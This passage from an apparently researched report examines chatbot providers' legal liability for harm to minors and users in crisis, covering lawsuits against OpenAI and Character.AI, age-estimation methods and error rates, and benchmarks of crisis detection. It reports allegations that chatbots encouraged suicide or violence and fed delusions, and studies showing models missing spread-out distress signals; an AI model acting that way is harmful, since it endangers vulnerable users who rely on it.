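In February 2026 a San Francisco court grouped the Shamblin case with other suits against OpenAI (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Plaintiffs were still adding cases in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

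### Users who attacked other people

In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the court accepts that OpenAI could not have known, the plaintiff could not meet even a "should have known" standard.

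That argument would be harder to make about the shooting in British Columbia, the case behind Lior's proposal for a duty to warn. OpenAI had suspended the attacker's account in June 2025, months before the attack, and did not tell the police. Providers do not normally suspend users without a reason, so the suspension is evidence that the company had noticed something serious. It does not prove that anyone there knew what she would do or when. The suspension also meant that the company could not see anything more she might have written on that account.

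### The state suits and knowledge of children as a group

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits. They coordinated the cases and shared lawyers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found large identical passages in the complaints. The eight suits are therefore better treated as one set of allegations than as eight independent investigations.

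The states mainly claim that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage suicide and violence, fed delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, and that its safeguards were easy to get around. As evidence of what OpenAI knew, they cite whistleblowers and other insiders who had indicated that the company should have been aware of the dangers. They also say the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings contributed to a false appearance of safety.

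The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and without taking appropriate steps to find out which users were children. This claim is closer to the knowledge tests in the chatbot laws. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users.

To win on deception, a state would mainly have to prove what OpenAI knew about its product and its young users in general, not that it knew a particular child's age. That makes the state suits easier to prove on this point than a family's claim, but they will show less about how a provider recognises an individual minor.

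The suits against chat companies resemble earlier ones against social media companies. In 2026, juries returned verdicts against Meta and YouTube in cases over harm to young users. The plaintiffs proved what the companies knew largely through internal documents about young people's use of the platforms, and did not have to show that employees knew of a particular child's distress. The verdicts do not show which documents persuaded the jurors. A chat company's records include private conversations between its own product and the person who was harmed, evidence that the social media cases largely lacked.

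### Chat logs as evidence

A chat log does not depend on anyone's memory, so it can supply the evidence of visible signs that the crash victim in the Dallas restaurant case lacked. The Raine family's lawyers could count messages by week and show that the number of flags increased. That is close to having video of the customer at the bar, which plaintiffs in dram shop cases rarely have.

Logs can also reveal things that nobody else knew. Sewell's parents saw him withdraw and took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. According to Garcia, the therapist did not know about Character.AI and suspected social media. Character.AI had the chats, which his parents and therapist did not, but apparently was not reviewing them.

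A log still has to be interpreted. Sewell wrote to the Game of Thrones characters under invented names, so a jury would have to decide which sentences expressed his own feelings and which belonged to the story. Garcia's lawyers noted another difficulty. Character.AI let users edit a chatbot's replies, and the page marked these replies as edited but did not show the originals, which the lawyers expected the company to have.

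A transcript proves what the user typed and what the model replied, but not that anyone at the company read it. The most direct evidence about what the company knew is in the classifier scores, the notes of any employee who reviewed the account, and internal discussions about what to do with flagged users. Families can usually get these records only through discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents. A settlement ends that process, often before the public learns what the documents contain.

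Even the transcript can be hard for a family to get. Garcia spent two months investigating and recovered some of the chats by resetting her son's password, according to Tech Justice Law's *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (2025). She testified in September 2025 that her lawyers had read the messages he sent in his last minutes but she had not been allowed to, because the company claimed they were confidential "trade secrets". The Raines found their son's chats by searching his devices, and their lawyers say ChatGPT's role would otherwise have stayed hidden.

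In the Raine case, OpenAI says that the family quoted only parts of the chats, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal, PC Gamer reports. Sealing protects a dead boy's private thoughts, but it leaves the public with only the excerpts chosen by each side's lawyers, so outsiders cannot check OpenAI's claim of 100 prompts against the family's version.

The duty to preserve records in California's SB 1119 depends on the provider's actual knowledge of the death or serious harm. Families who do not know that their child used a chatbot cannot tell the provider, so the duty may never begin in the cases where a record would reveal the most.

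Another risk is bankruptcy, which normally halts lawsuits against the company and leaves families with unresolved claims to join the other creditors. Character.AI filed for protection from its creditors on 12 October 2026, citing high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million and Disney's opening bid at $20 million, so a sale at that price would not cover everything creditors are owed. The company says in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it will shut the platform down if no suitable buyer appears. Someone would then have to take charge of the chat records.

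### When a suicide breaks the chain of causation

Even if a provider knew of the risk, a family must also show that the provider's conduct caused the death. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that breaks the chain between an earlier wrong and the death. Judges once applied much the same reasoning to bars, holding that drinking the alcohol, not selling it, caused a crash.

One established exception covers institutions that take charge of a person. In the Garcia case, the Florida judge noted that a hospital's duty to prevent a patient's suicide comes from its ability to supervise, monitor and restrain the patient. Garcia conceded that Character.AI had no physical custody of Sewell but argued that its control over the app was enough. The judge found she had cited no authority for that.

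A different exception applies when the defendant caused the mental state that led to the death. Under section 455 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a defendant who negligently causes someone's insanity is also liable if that person then harms himself while unable to understand the act or resist the impulse. The Shamblins' allegation that ChatGPT caused their son's mental illness might fit this rule, but they would need medical evidence that his illness was that severe and that the chats caused it.

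Families can also make a broader argument based on foreseeability. By analogy with New Jersey's 1959 tavern decision, they can argue that if a reply is negligent because it might encourage a suicidal user to act, the provider is not excused when he does. The judge in Garcia's case applied Florida's general rule that a duty arises whenever someone's conduct creates a foreseeable risk that they can control. That ruling was about duty, and a jury would still have had to decide whether the chats caused Sewell's death.

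What a provider knew matters to causation as well as negligence. The more clearly a user has stated a suicide plan, the harder it is for the provider to call the death unforeseeable, and the stronger the case that it should have replied differently. A provider that knew only that some of its many users were suicidal has a better argument that a particular death was too remote for liability.

Adam Raine's history of suicidal thoughts could help either side in the Raine case. OpenAI says he had shown risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. That history makes it more plausible that he would have died anyway. But his parents' lawyers quote him telling ChatGPT about it, and a provider that has been told a user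 is already at risk has less excuse for a careless reply. California law also does not require the provider's conduct to be the only cause, as long as it was a substantial factor in the harm.

The argument that the user made his own choice is weaker when the user is a child. Courts generally compare a child's conduct with that of a reasonable child of the same age, intelligence and experience, so a jury would probably assign a 14-year-old a smaller share of the blame than an adult who did the same thing. Contract terms also give providers less protection, because minors can generally cancel their contracts.

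A child usually has a parent who can step in. Garcia alleges that she would have stopped Sewell from using the app if she had known its dangers, and the judge found this enough to support her claim that the company should have warned her. The parents of a 23-year-old like Shamblin have no comparable power to take away his account, and in California even a psychiatrist had no duty to tell an adult patient's parents that she was a danger to herself. Shamblin's family therefore depends more on proving that the replies themselves contributed to his death.

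## Can a service tell that a user is a minor without checking identity?

A provider can probably find most of the minors on its service without asking for identity documents. But every method misses some minors and misclassifies some adults, and none reliably tells a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. These error rates matter in court because a "should have known" test covers only what a reasonable check would have found. They also matter to providers because Colorado's law and, in practice, California's SB 1119 will make many of them estimate ages in 2027.

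### Asking the user

The cheapest method is self-declaration, in which the user types a date of birth or ticks a box. A child can defeat it by lying. In an analysis of a bill on age signals, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) concluded that this method provides no real verification.

*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of how young people use Character.AI, reports anecdotal evidence that weak enforcement made it easy to sign up with a false age. Young people were still sharing their characters and chats on TikTok while the company was building a separate product for under-18s.

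A declared age is still useful when it is low. Few adults have a reason to claim to be 15, so a provider can safely believe a user who does. ChatGPT automatically applies extra safeguards to teenagers who give their real age at sign-up. A declared age of 21 is much weaker evidence, because a 14-year-old who wants the adult service would type the same thing. Texas liquor law likewise gives no protection to a seller who relies on a customer's word that he is 21.

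### Reading what the user writes

Some children state their age in the chat, as Sewell Setzer's mother alleges he did. To identify minors this way, a provider needs only the text and a way to detect such statements. The method fails when users are quoting someone, playing a character or remembering their own childhood.

Most users never state their age, so software has to infer it from other clues. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, used a language model to find Reddit posts that teenagers had probably written. The model's instructions treated a mention of high school or of a parent's control as strong evidence, homework and exams as moderate evidence, and slang as too weak to count alone. One very strong clue plus one moderate clue was enough. The remark about ninth-grade homework would probably pass that test, although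 a parent could have typed it.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, measured how well a model can identify minors from whole conversations. They generated 8,328 dialogues in Chinese and kept 1,665 for the final test, half of which had a minor as the speaker. None of the test dialogues stated an age or school stage. The adults were deliberately hard to distinguish from teenagers, and included university students and people studying for professional exams.

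The system had to support its answer with short quotations from the dialogue and check that each clue was about the speaker, not a sibling or the speaker's past. It caught 90.4% of the minors and wrongly flagged about 6% of the adults. Of the people it flagged, 93.6% were minors. The same model with a simple prompt caught slightly fewer minors and wrongly flagged about 18% of the adults. The task is hard for people too. Fifty adults who read 40 of the more difficult dialogues were right 73% of the time.

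These dialogues were synthetic, and real chats are messier. A real 14-year-old may also try to pass as an adult, which the invented ones had no reason to do. The results show that a careful system can do much better than a crude one, but not how well either would perform on a live service.

Writing style is less reliable than content. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten exam answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" and asked them to match the answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written in a formal, cautious style. Claude Fable 5 identified him in 33 of 36 trials, GPT-5.6 Sol in 20 of 40 and DeepSeek V4 in 4 of 42. DeepSeek V4 also had the highest average self-rated confidence, at 88%.

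When Lee removed the list of ages and asked how old each writer was, even Fable 5 was close to the 17-year-old's true age in only about a quarter of trials. Providers face this harder version of the task. Lee used only three texts, chosen because they contradict the stereotype, so the test can't show how often the mistake happens. The models erred because they took formality for maturity, so a system that relied on style could miss conscientious students in particular.

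Younger children often talk to a service instead of typing. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, played recordings of American schoolchildren, all under 13, to three models that accept audio. The models judged the child to be over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of their answers, depending on the model and the recording. They did worse with only written transcripts, and two of them judged more than half of a group of 8- to 11-year-olds to be over 13. Many voice products convert speech to text before the model receives it, which discards the best evidence that the speaker is a child.

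The models were not the newest, and later ones may do better. But one of the failures had little to do with the model. A faulty software library scrambled the recordings without producing an error message, and Gemini 2.5 Flash confidently described mature adult voices. Its age estimates for children aged 5 to 10 averaged about 37. A provider that tested only the model would have missed the fault, so a family's lawyer would want to know whether the provider had tested the whole system as users encountered it.

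Repeated attempts also weaken any check. In recordings with background noise, Gemini answered the over-13 question wrongly 6.1% of the time. But when researchers asked that question 27 times for each child, Gemini was wrong at least once for 68% of the children. A service that lets a child try again until she passes therefore has a far higher error rate than its published one.

### Predicting age from behaviour

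Some signals of age don't depend on any particular message from the user. OpenAI began using them on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), its model combines the user's declared age with how long the account has existed, when the user is usually active and how usage changes over time. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a user talks about. Each of these signals is weak. Teachers also discuss school topics, and a new account that is active after four in the afternoon could belong to a teenager or a shift worker.

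If the model predicts that a user may be under 18, ChatGPT moves the account to a version for teenagers, even if the user gave an adult's date of birth. That version limits content such as graphic violence and sexual or romantic role-play. The account keeps working, and the user receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. An adult can get the full service back by sending a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside verification company. In Italy, Persona may ask for both.

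OpenAI's two accounts of the system give no error rate. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing Wall Street Journal reporting, says the system at times mistook roughly 12% of minors for adults. With about 100 million under-age users a week, that would put some 12 million minors on the adult service. The figure dates from early 2026 at the latest, and OpenAI may have improved the system since.

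OpenAI also says that it defaults to the safer version when it is not confident of someone's age. That protects users whose signals are mixed, but a 16-year-old whose account looks clearly adult still gets the adult service. Conversely, TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults complained of being stuck in the teenage version after the global launch.

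Meta also builds age prediction into its products, according to Stewart and colleagues.

### From error rates to numbers of people

In a hypothetical example, a service has 1,000,000 users, 10% of them minors, and a classifier that catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. The classifier flags 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, and misses 10,000 minors. A third of the flagged users are adults, even though only 5% of adults are wrongly flagged, because adults outnumber minors nine to one.

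The general formula is:

share of flagged users who are minors = (p × c) ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × w)

In these calculations, p is the proportion of users who are minors, c is the proportion of minors the classifier catches, and w is the proportion of adults it wrongly flags. In the example, the proportion of flagged users who are minors is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.045), or two-thirds. The number of minors missed is the total number of users × p × (1 − c).

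A classifier normally produces a score, and the provider chooses the score at which it treats a user as a minor. With a lower threshold, the provider identifies more minors but also misclassifies more adults. The table continues the invented example.

| Threshold | Minors caught | Adults wrongly flagged | Minors missed | Adults among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (catches 70%, wrongly flags 1%) | 70,000 | 9,000 | 30,000 | 11% |
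| Middle (catches 90%, wrongly flags 5%) | 90,000 | 45,000 | 10,000 | 33% |
| Low (catches 98%, wrongly flags 20%) | 98,000 | 180,000 | 2,000 | 65% |

If the provider lowers the threshold from middle to low, it finds 8,000 more children but wrongly flags 135,000 more adults. Only a better classifier can reduce both the number of children missed and the number of adults wrongly flagged.

The share of flagged users who are actually minors depends as much on the proportion of minors on the service as on the classifier. In Zhang and colleagues' test, half of the speakers were minors, and 94% of the people the system flagged were minors. If only 10% of the speakers had been minors, about 62% of those flagged would have been. On a tax-advice service where 2% of users are minors, the classifier with the middle threshold would flag 18,000 minors and 49,000 adults.

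This affects what a flag proves in court. On a homework service, a flag might well give the provider reason to know that the user is a minor. On the tax service, nearly three-quarters of flagged users would be adults, so a reasonable person who saw only the flag would infer that the user was probably an adult. A plaintiff would need more evidence, such as a remark by the user about school.

The right threshold also depends on what happens to the people flagged. A wrongly flagged adult on ChatGPT loses some features until he verifies his age. Anthropic requires Claude users to be at least 18, and said in December 2025 that it would automatically deactivate the accounts of users it identified as minors, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5*. SQ Magazine reports that users Anthropic suspects of being under 18 can show their age through another company,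 Yoti, including with an age estimate from a selfie. Because a wrongly flagged adult can lose access to Claude entirely, Anthropic has more reason than OpenAI to set a high threshold, but that would leave more minors using a service meant for adults.

### Estimating age from a face

Facial age estimation software guesses how old a person looks from just a photo or short video, without identifying them, and the service can delete the image right afterwards.

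The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public test of software that estimates age from a photograph of a face. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) used about eleven million photographs of people whose ages were on record, taken from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. The August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms. On the immigration-office photographs of people aged 18 to 24, the algorithms' average errors ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years.

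With an error of two years, a service can't reliably keep minors out by admitting everyone who looks 18. It can instead set a higher threshold, such as 25, and ask anyone who looks younger for other proof of age. NIST measured how many people of each age pass. The table gives its results on immigration-office photos for the algorithms that passed the fewest 17-year-olds at a threshold of 25 (from Idemia) and the most (from Hangzhuo AIlu), and for one from Yoti.

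| Algorithm | 14-year-olds who pass at 25 | 17-year-olds who pass at 25 | 17-year-olds who pass at 28 | 18-year-olds who pass at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia (idemia-002) | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Yoti (yoti-003) | 1.0% | 6.7% | 1.9% | 8.7% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu (hzailu-001) | 24.6% | 52.2% | 26.3% | 59.0% |

Results depend heavily on the algorithm. The best ones stop nearly all 14-year-olds and most 17-year-olds, but they also stop nearly all 18-year-olds. With the Yoti algorithm and a threshold of 25, more than nine in ten 18-year-olds would have to prove their age another way. A face can show that someone is not a 12-year-old, but not that she turned 18 last month.

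That makes selfies less useful for appeals. The adults a classifier is most likely to mistake for minors are presumably 18 and 19. If the company checking selfies uses a threshold like NIST's, most of them will have to send an ID.

The software is also less accurate for some groups. On the same type of photos, an algorithm from Innovatrics passed about 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa at a threshold of 25, but about 1.4% of girls that age born in East Asia and 2% of 17-year-old boys born in East Africa. A provider that published only its average error would hide how much less it protected some girls than others.

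NIST's photos came from official settings. Many algorithms did worse on the border photos, which officers take with a webcam and which may be more like a selfie taken in a bedroom. The tests also left out make-up, disguises and repeated attempts. The software is improving, however. In NIST's May 2026 update, the lowest rate of wrongly passing people at a threshold of 25 was 1.7%, give or take a percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

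### Age signals and knowledge by law

From 1 January 2027, California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) will require operating systems to supply the age signals that SB 1119 directs operators to use first. Whoever sets up a phone or computer will enter the age or birth date of its main user, and the operating system will convert this into an age bracket for apps. Developers must request the signal when a user downloads and launches the app. For apps downloaded before 2027, developers have until July 2027 to request it.

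The law deems a developer that receives an age signal to have actual knowledge of the user's age range, so a child's lawyer could prove knowledge just by showing that the signal arrived. According to *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*, a guide by the law firm Kelley Drye, that knowledge extends to every platform on which the developer offers the app. If a girl's phone identifies her as 14, the provider may therefore be expected to treat her as 14 when she signs in on a laptop.

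Apple and Google don't have to verify the age the account holder enters, so the signal is still self-declaration. It is better than other self-declaration because a parent, who has less reason to lie, often sets up a child's first phone, and because one honest answer reaches every app. But a teenager who sets up her own phone can enter a false date. Utah and Texas passed stricter laws in 2025 that require app stores to verify ages by commercially available or reasonable methods.

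AB 1043 makes an exception where the developer has "clear and convincing" information that the user's age is different from the one signaled, a standard that normally requires a fact to be highly probable, not just more likely than not. If the girl with the ninth-grade homework were using her father's device, her one remark would probably not be enough to override the device's adult signal, but a stored profile that included her grade, her teachers' names and her fifteenth birthday probably would be.

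It is harder to judge whether a classifier's flag makes it highly probable that a user is a minor. With the middle threshold in the invented example, a flagged user has a two-thirds chance of being a minor, which is well short of highly probable. With the high threshold the chance is 89%, and a court could rule either way on whether that is highly probable.

The exception covers information that the developer already has, and the Act does not appear to require the developer to look for more. A provider that receives an adult signal and never analyses its chats will rarely have evidence against the signal, while a provider with a good classifier will have such evidence about many users. AB 1043 thus removes the advantage of not knowing a user's age when the signal identifies the user as a child, but leaves some of that advantage when the signal wrongly identifies a child as an adult.

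California's Attorney General enforces the Act, with penalties of up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. Operating system providers and app stores that try in good faith to comply are not liable for a wrong signal. Nobody is liable under the Act when the person using the device is not the user the signal describes, and this is the only protection developers have. The Act doesn't set rules for how developers must treat a user they know is a minor. Those duties come from other laws, such as COPPA.

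Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, who wrote the Act, proposed changes to it in a 2026 bill, AB 1856. The Motion Picture Association had pointed out that a developer with strong evidence against a signal might still be deemed to know the age in the signal. The version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered that April would instead deem the developer to know the age shown by the stronger evidence. An age that a parent had given for a child's profile in a family account would count as clear and convincing evidence.

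The April amendments would also forbid companies to prompt users for different age information. That would stop an app from nudging a child to claim to be older. Read literally, the ban might also stop a chat service from asking a user's age when it doubts a signal that the user is an adult.

AB 1043 covers apps, so a chat service that opens in a browser may get no age signal. Under the amendments, browsers would pass the signal only to websites that another law requires to verify ages. It is unclear whether SB 1119's duty to determine age would meet that condition. The industry group TechNet objected that websites have no uniform way to receive signals.

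In some US states, people whom the app store identifies as under 18 can't create a Claude account or sign in to one on the mobile app, according to Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction*.

### Proving age without giving a name

With an anonymous proof of age, a bank, government office or specialist company, rather than the chat service, checks a person's identity document once and puts a digitally signed credential on her phone. When the chat service requests proof of age, the phone proves that she is over 18 without sending her name or date of birth. Some designs use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

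*Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (2026), a research review, distinguishes the claim that someone meets an age threshold from a numerical age estimate or an age band. A chat service that offers one version for adults and another for minors needs only the threshold claim, which would reveal very little else about the user.

Somebody still has to check identity at the start. People without documents can't take part, and the California committee noted that many adolescents have none. A minor can also borrow an older brother's phone. The biggest limitation is that the proof can show only that a user is an adult. If a user offers no proof, the service can't tell whether they are a child or an adult who has no credential or doesn't want to use one.

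### Protecting everyone by default

Under SB 1119, a provider can also skip determining ages and give every user the protections it would give a child. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022, which a court had blocked as of October 2025, offered the same choice.

Some protections for minors burden adults more than others. A reminder that the chatbot is not a person barely inconveniences an adult, so a provider has little reason to work out who should see it. A ban on violent fiction or a two-hour daily limit restricts adults much more. A provider could therefore apply the less restrictive protections to everyone and check ages only for the features it wants to reserve for adults.

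Providers can also use the default only when a check gives no answer. Stewart and colleagues calculated the effect for one model, which often refused to judge age from six-second recordings. Among the answers it gave, 42.5% wrongly put a child over 13. A provider can choose how to treat refusals with a single setting. If the service treated every refusal as a sign that the speaker was a child, it would wrongly pass 14.7% of attempts, compared with 80.1% if it treated every refusal as a sign of an older user.

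### Privacy objections and replies

Privacy advocates object to every method that collects evidence of age, though for different reasons. Identity documents are the most accurate evidence, but they are also the most dangerous if leaked. The California committee warned that users might have to send them to dozens of platforms, and a breach at Discord, a messaging service, exposed about 70,000 photos of IDs.

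Providers reply that they can limit what they keep. Persona deletes a ChatGPT user's selfie or ID within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age prediction. Anthropic has somewhat more access. Persona holds the images, but Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them and can view the records through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Users still objected when Anthropic's June 2026 privacy policy provided for such checks, as the headline of Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* indicates.

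A device signal reveals much less, since an app learns only an age bracket and the law limits how companies may share it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, still opposes AB 1043. It argues that developers who are deemed to know that a user is a minor will exclude minors instead of working out their duties to them. It adds that many families, especially poorer ones, share devices, and that the rules burden small and open-source developers most. More companies would ask for people's ages, which increases the risk of misuse and breaches.

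The argument about exclusion is the most serious, because excluding minors is the easiest way to comply. Anthropic's use of app-store signals shows how simple exclusion is, although the company was enforcing its own existing ban on minors. The California committee shared some of this concern. It rejected a film industry proposal to let developers tell app stores that they don't want minors, reasoning that any company wishing to avoid the law would then shut children out.

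Age prediction requires a provider to analyse what people write, or at least how they behave, though supporters sometimes present it as the private alternative because nobody has to show a document. Most of the people analysed are adults, and people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and debts. Zhang and colleagues warn that inferring a sensitive fact from indirect language creates risks to privacy and of misuse. They recommend against serious automatic action based on such a result alone, and say uncertain cases should go to a human reviewer, with a right of appeal for the user.

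Estimating a user's age from their chats creates a privacy risk, even though the service already has to process every message to answer it. The estimate can leave a lasting record that the writer is "probably 15", which someone could steal, sell or demand in a lawsuit. A provider could reduce the risk by storing only which version of the service the user should get. It could also run the analysis only when a conversation gives some reason to. Zhang and colleagues tested a trigger of this kind, and their improved version still missed about 14% of the requests that called for an age check. A provider that faced liability for every child it missed would be tempted to analyse every user.

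An adult who doesn't want OpenAI to infer their age from how they use the service can opt out by verifying their age, if verification is available for their account. This requires showing their face or passport to another company, Persona. Once Persona confirms their age, OpenAI stops predicting it.

Deleting evidence from age checks quickly protects users, but it can leave a provider with little to show a court. If a family claims the provider should have known their daughter was 14, the provider will want to explain why it treated her as an adult, but it may have only the result of a check it can no longer reconstruct. A record of the check's method, date and score would help the provider's defence without requiring it to keep her photograph.

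## Can a service tell that a user is in crisis?

A provider has to infer from the conversation whether a user is in crisis, because no document or device signal shows it. Current services usually catch a plain statement of suicidal intent, but they are much worse at catching signs that appear one at a time in ordinary requests. Because crises are rare, even an accurate detector mostly flags users who are not in crisis.

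Detecting distress and responding well to it are separate abilities. A service can detect that a user is desperate and still reply badly, or reply kindly but miss the danger. In a lawsuit, detection mainly bears on what the provider knew, and the reply bears on whether the provider took reasonable care.

### How detection works

The simplest detectors are keyword rules, which search for fixed words and phrases. They are inexpensive to run and easy for a provider to explain to a court. But a rule that searches for mentions of suicide also flags a student writing about *Hamlet*, and it misses a user who writes that nobody will have to worry about her much longer.

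A classifier that scores one message at a time does better, because it learns from examples and can usually recognize "this exam is killing me" as a joke. But it ignores earlier messages, which may be why the last photograph Adam Raine sent to ChatGPT allegedly scored 0% for self-harm risk.

Software can also review a whole conversation, or several, and judge the remarks together. This takes more computing power and requires analysing far more of what users write. In May 2026, OpenAI announced updates of this kind in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, saying they would identify subtle cues as they build up over time.

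Finally, the chat model itself has the context of the conversation and can ask the user questions. But its main task is to do what the user requested, so it may treat signs of distress as incidental.

Providers combine these methods. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that by September 2025 OpenAI had begun sending conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower model that applied the company's safety guidelines more consistently. This routing changes the reply but does not alert anyone.

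One part of a service can detect a fact that another part never acts on. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, describes an example involving age. The institute's testers registered accounts as 19-year-olds and then wrote as young teenagers, using about 1,000 prompts over seven days. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged in its replies that the user was 13, but OpenAI's age-prediction system never moved the accounts to the teenage version. The same could happen in a crisis if the chat model replied sympathetically but the system that alerts a parent detected nothing.

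These methods also leave different evidence. A classifier produces a score that the provider can store. A chat model's assessment of a conversation may leave no record except the reply, unless the provider saves the reasoning that some models write before answering.

### Signs spread over many messages

In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether it matters how a user reveals distress. They scripted 21 messages in which a young person asks for help with everyday tasks, such as replying to a friend or cooking with very few ingredients. To these they added five remarks that never stated a crisis but together suggested depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, at three levels of seriousness. In one version, the user apologises for being slow after sleeping badly.

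Each model received the same five remarks, either all in the last message or one in every fifth message. Three community mental health support workers in London helped write the scenarios. Two of them decided how strong a reply each scenario needed, from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside and addressing the user's safety. The table shows how often the final reply suggested any support, and how often it was at least as strong as both support workers expected.

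| Model | Suggested support, remarks together | Suggested support, remarks spread out | Met the standard, remarks together | Met the standard, remarks spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 91% | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 71% | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 96% | 31% | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 100% | 68% | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 57% | 26% | 4% |

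Every model replied more weakly when the user spread the remarks out. Grok 4.3 ignored the distress in 57% of its replies to spread-out remarks, compared with 1% when the remarks came together, so it often seems not to have detected them at all. GPT-5.5 usually detected something but responded too mildly. It suggested support in 71% of the spread-out conversations but met the support workers' standard in 3%.

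The results come from more than 7,400 conversations, so chance is not a serious worry. But the scoring measures how strong a reply was, not how good, and does not penalise overreaction. The replies were graded by Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same company as the two best performers. One of the researchers independently scored 80 of them, and the two sets of scores agreed closely.

The researchers also ran the models with reasoning switched off and without the instructions, classifiers and memory that a consumer product adds. The test therefore measured only the chat model's own reading of the user. A finished service might do better, particularly if it reviews whole conversations.

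Peart and colleagues review earlier work with similar results. DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts but to only 51.9% of implicit ones. Liu and colleagues gave three assistants the same user messages, either as a five-turn conversation or combined in a single prompt. The assistants intervened appropriately in 50% of cases with the conversation and 87.5% with the single prompt. The single prompt also included an instruction to consider all the earlier statements, which may explain part of the improvement, but a provider could give its own reviewing software the same instruction.

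The gap matters for a "should have known" test because a jury would read the transcript in one sitting, already knowing the outcome, much as if all five remarks had arrived in one message. Professionals miss scattered signs too. Of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services, staff had judged 88% to be at low or no immediate risk at the last contact. A court would need evidence of what a competent detector could have caught at the time.

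California's SB 243 requires a referral when a user "expresses" suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so a provider could comply fully and still miss most of the users in this test who hinted at depression.

### Noticing a risk and acting on it

Developers have released successors to most of the models that Peart and colleagues tested in June and July 2026. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these successors, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7. They were among the newest models available, though OpenAI has since released a newer one.

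Twelve American clinicians helped design the test, which has 106 scenarios and 983 variations on them. A language model played a teenager aged 13 to 17 and adapted its messages to each reply, for up to 20 exchanges. The researchers ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbot configurations. Another model graded the replies on 22 criteria, including whether the chatbot recognised suicidal thoughts, refused to help with self-harm, and avoided diagnosing illnesses.

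Each chatbot was tested with and without an added instruction that the user was a teenager and that safety came first. The instruction reduced the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. Without it, GPT-6.1 Sol failed least often, at 14.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash most often, at 62.4%. These rates overstate how often a typical user would see a failure, because failing any variation of a scenario counted as failing the whole scenario.

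On the criteria for acute harm, such as suicide risk and abuse, the instruction cut Claude Opus 5.5's failure rate from 26.5% to 10.5% and Gemini 4 Argon's from 52.6% to 30.2%. GPT-6.1 Sol's rate fell only from 15.4% to 12.7%, since it already did well without being told the user's age.

The instruction worked best against behaviour that it specifically discouraged. The failure rate for emotional dependence on the chatbot fell from 54% to 15%. But the chatbots missed indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time with or without the instruction. They also failed about three times in four to check for injury and suicidal intent after a teenager described recent self-harm. So a provider that correctly identifies a user as a minor can make its service safer for her in many ways and still miss that she is in danger.

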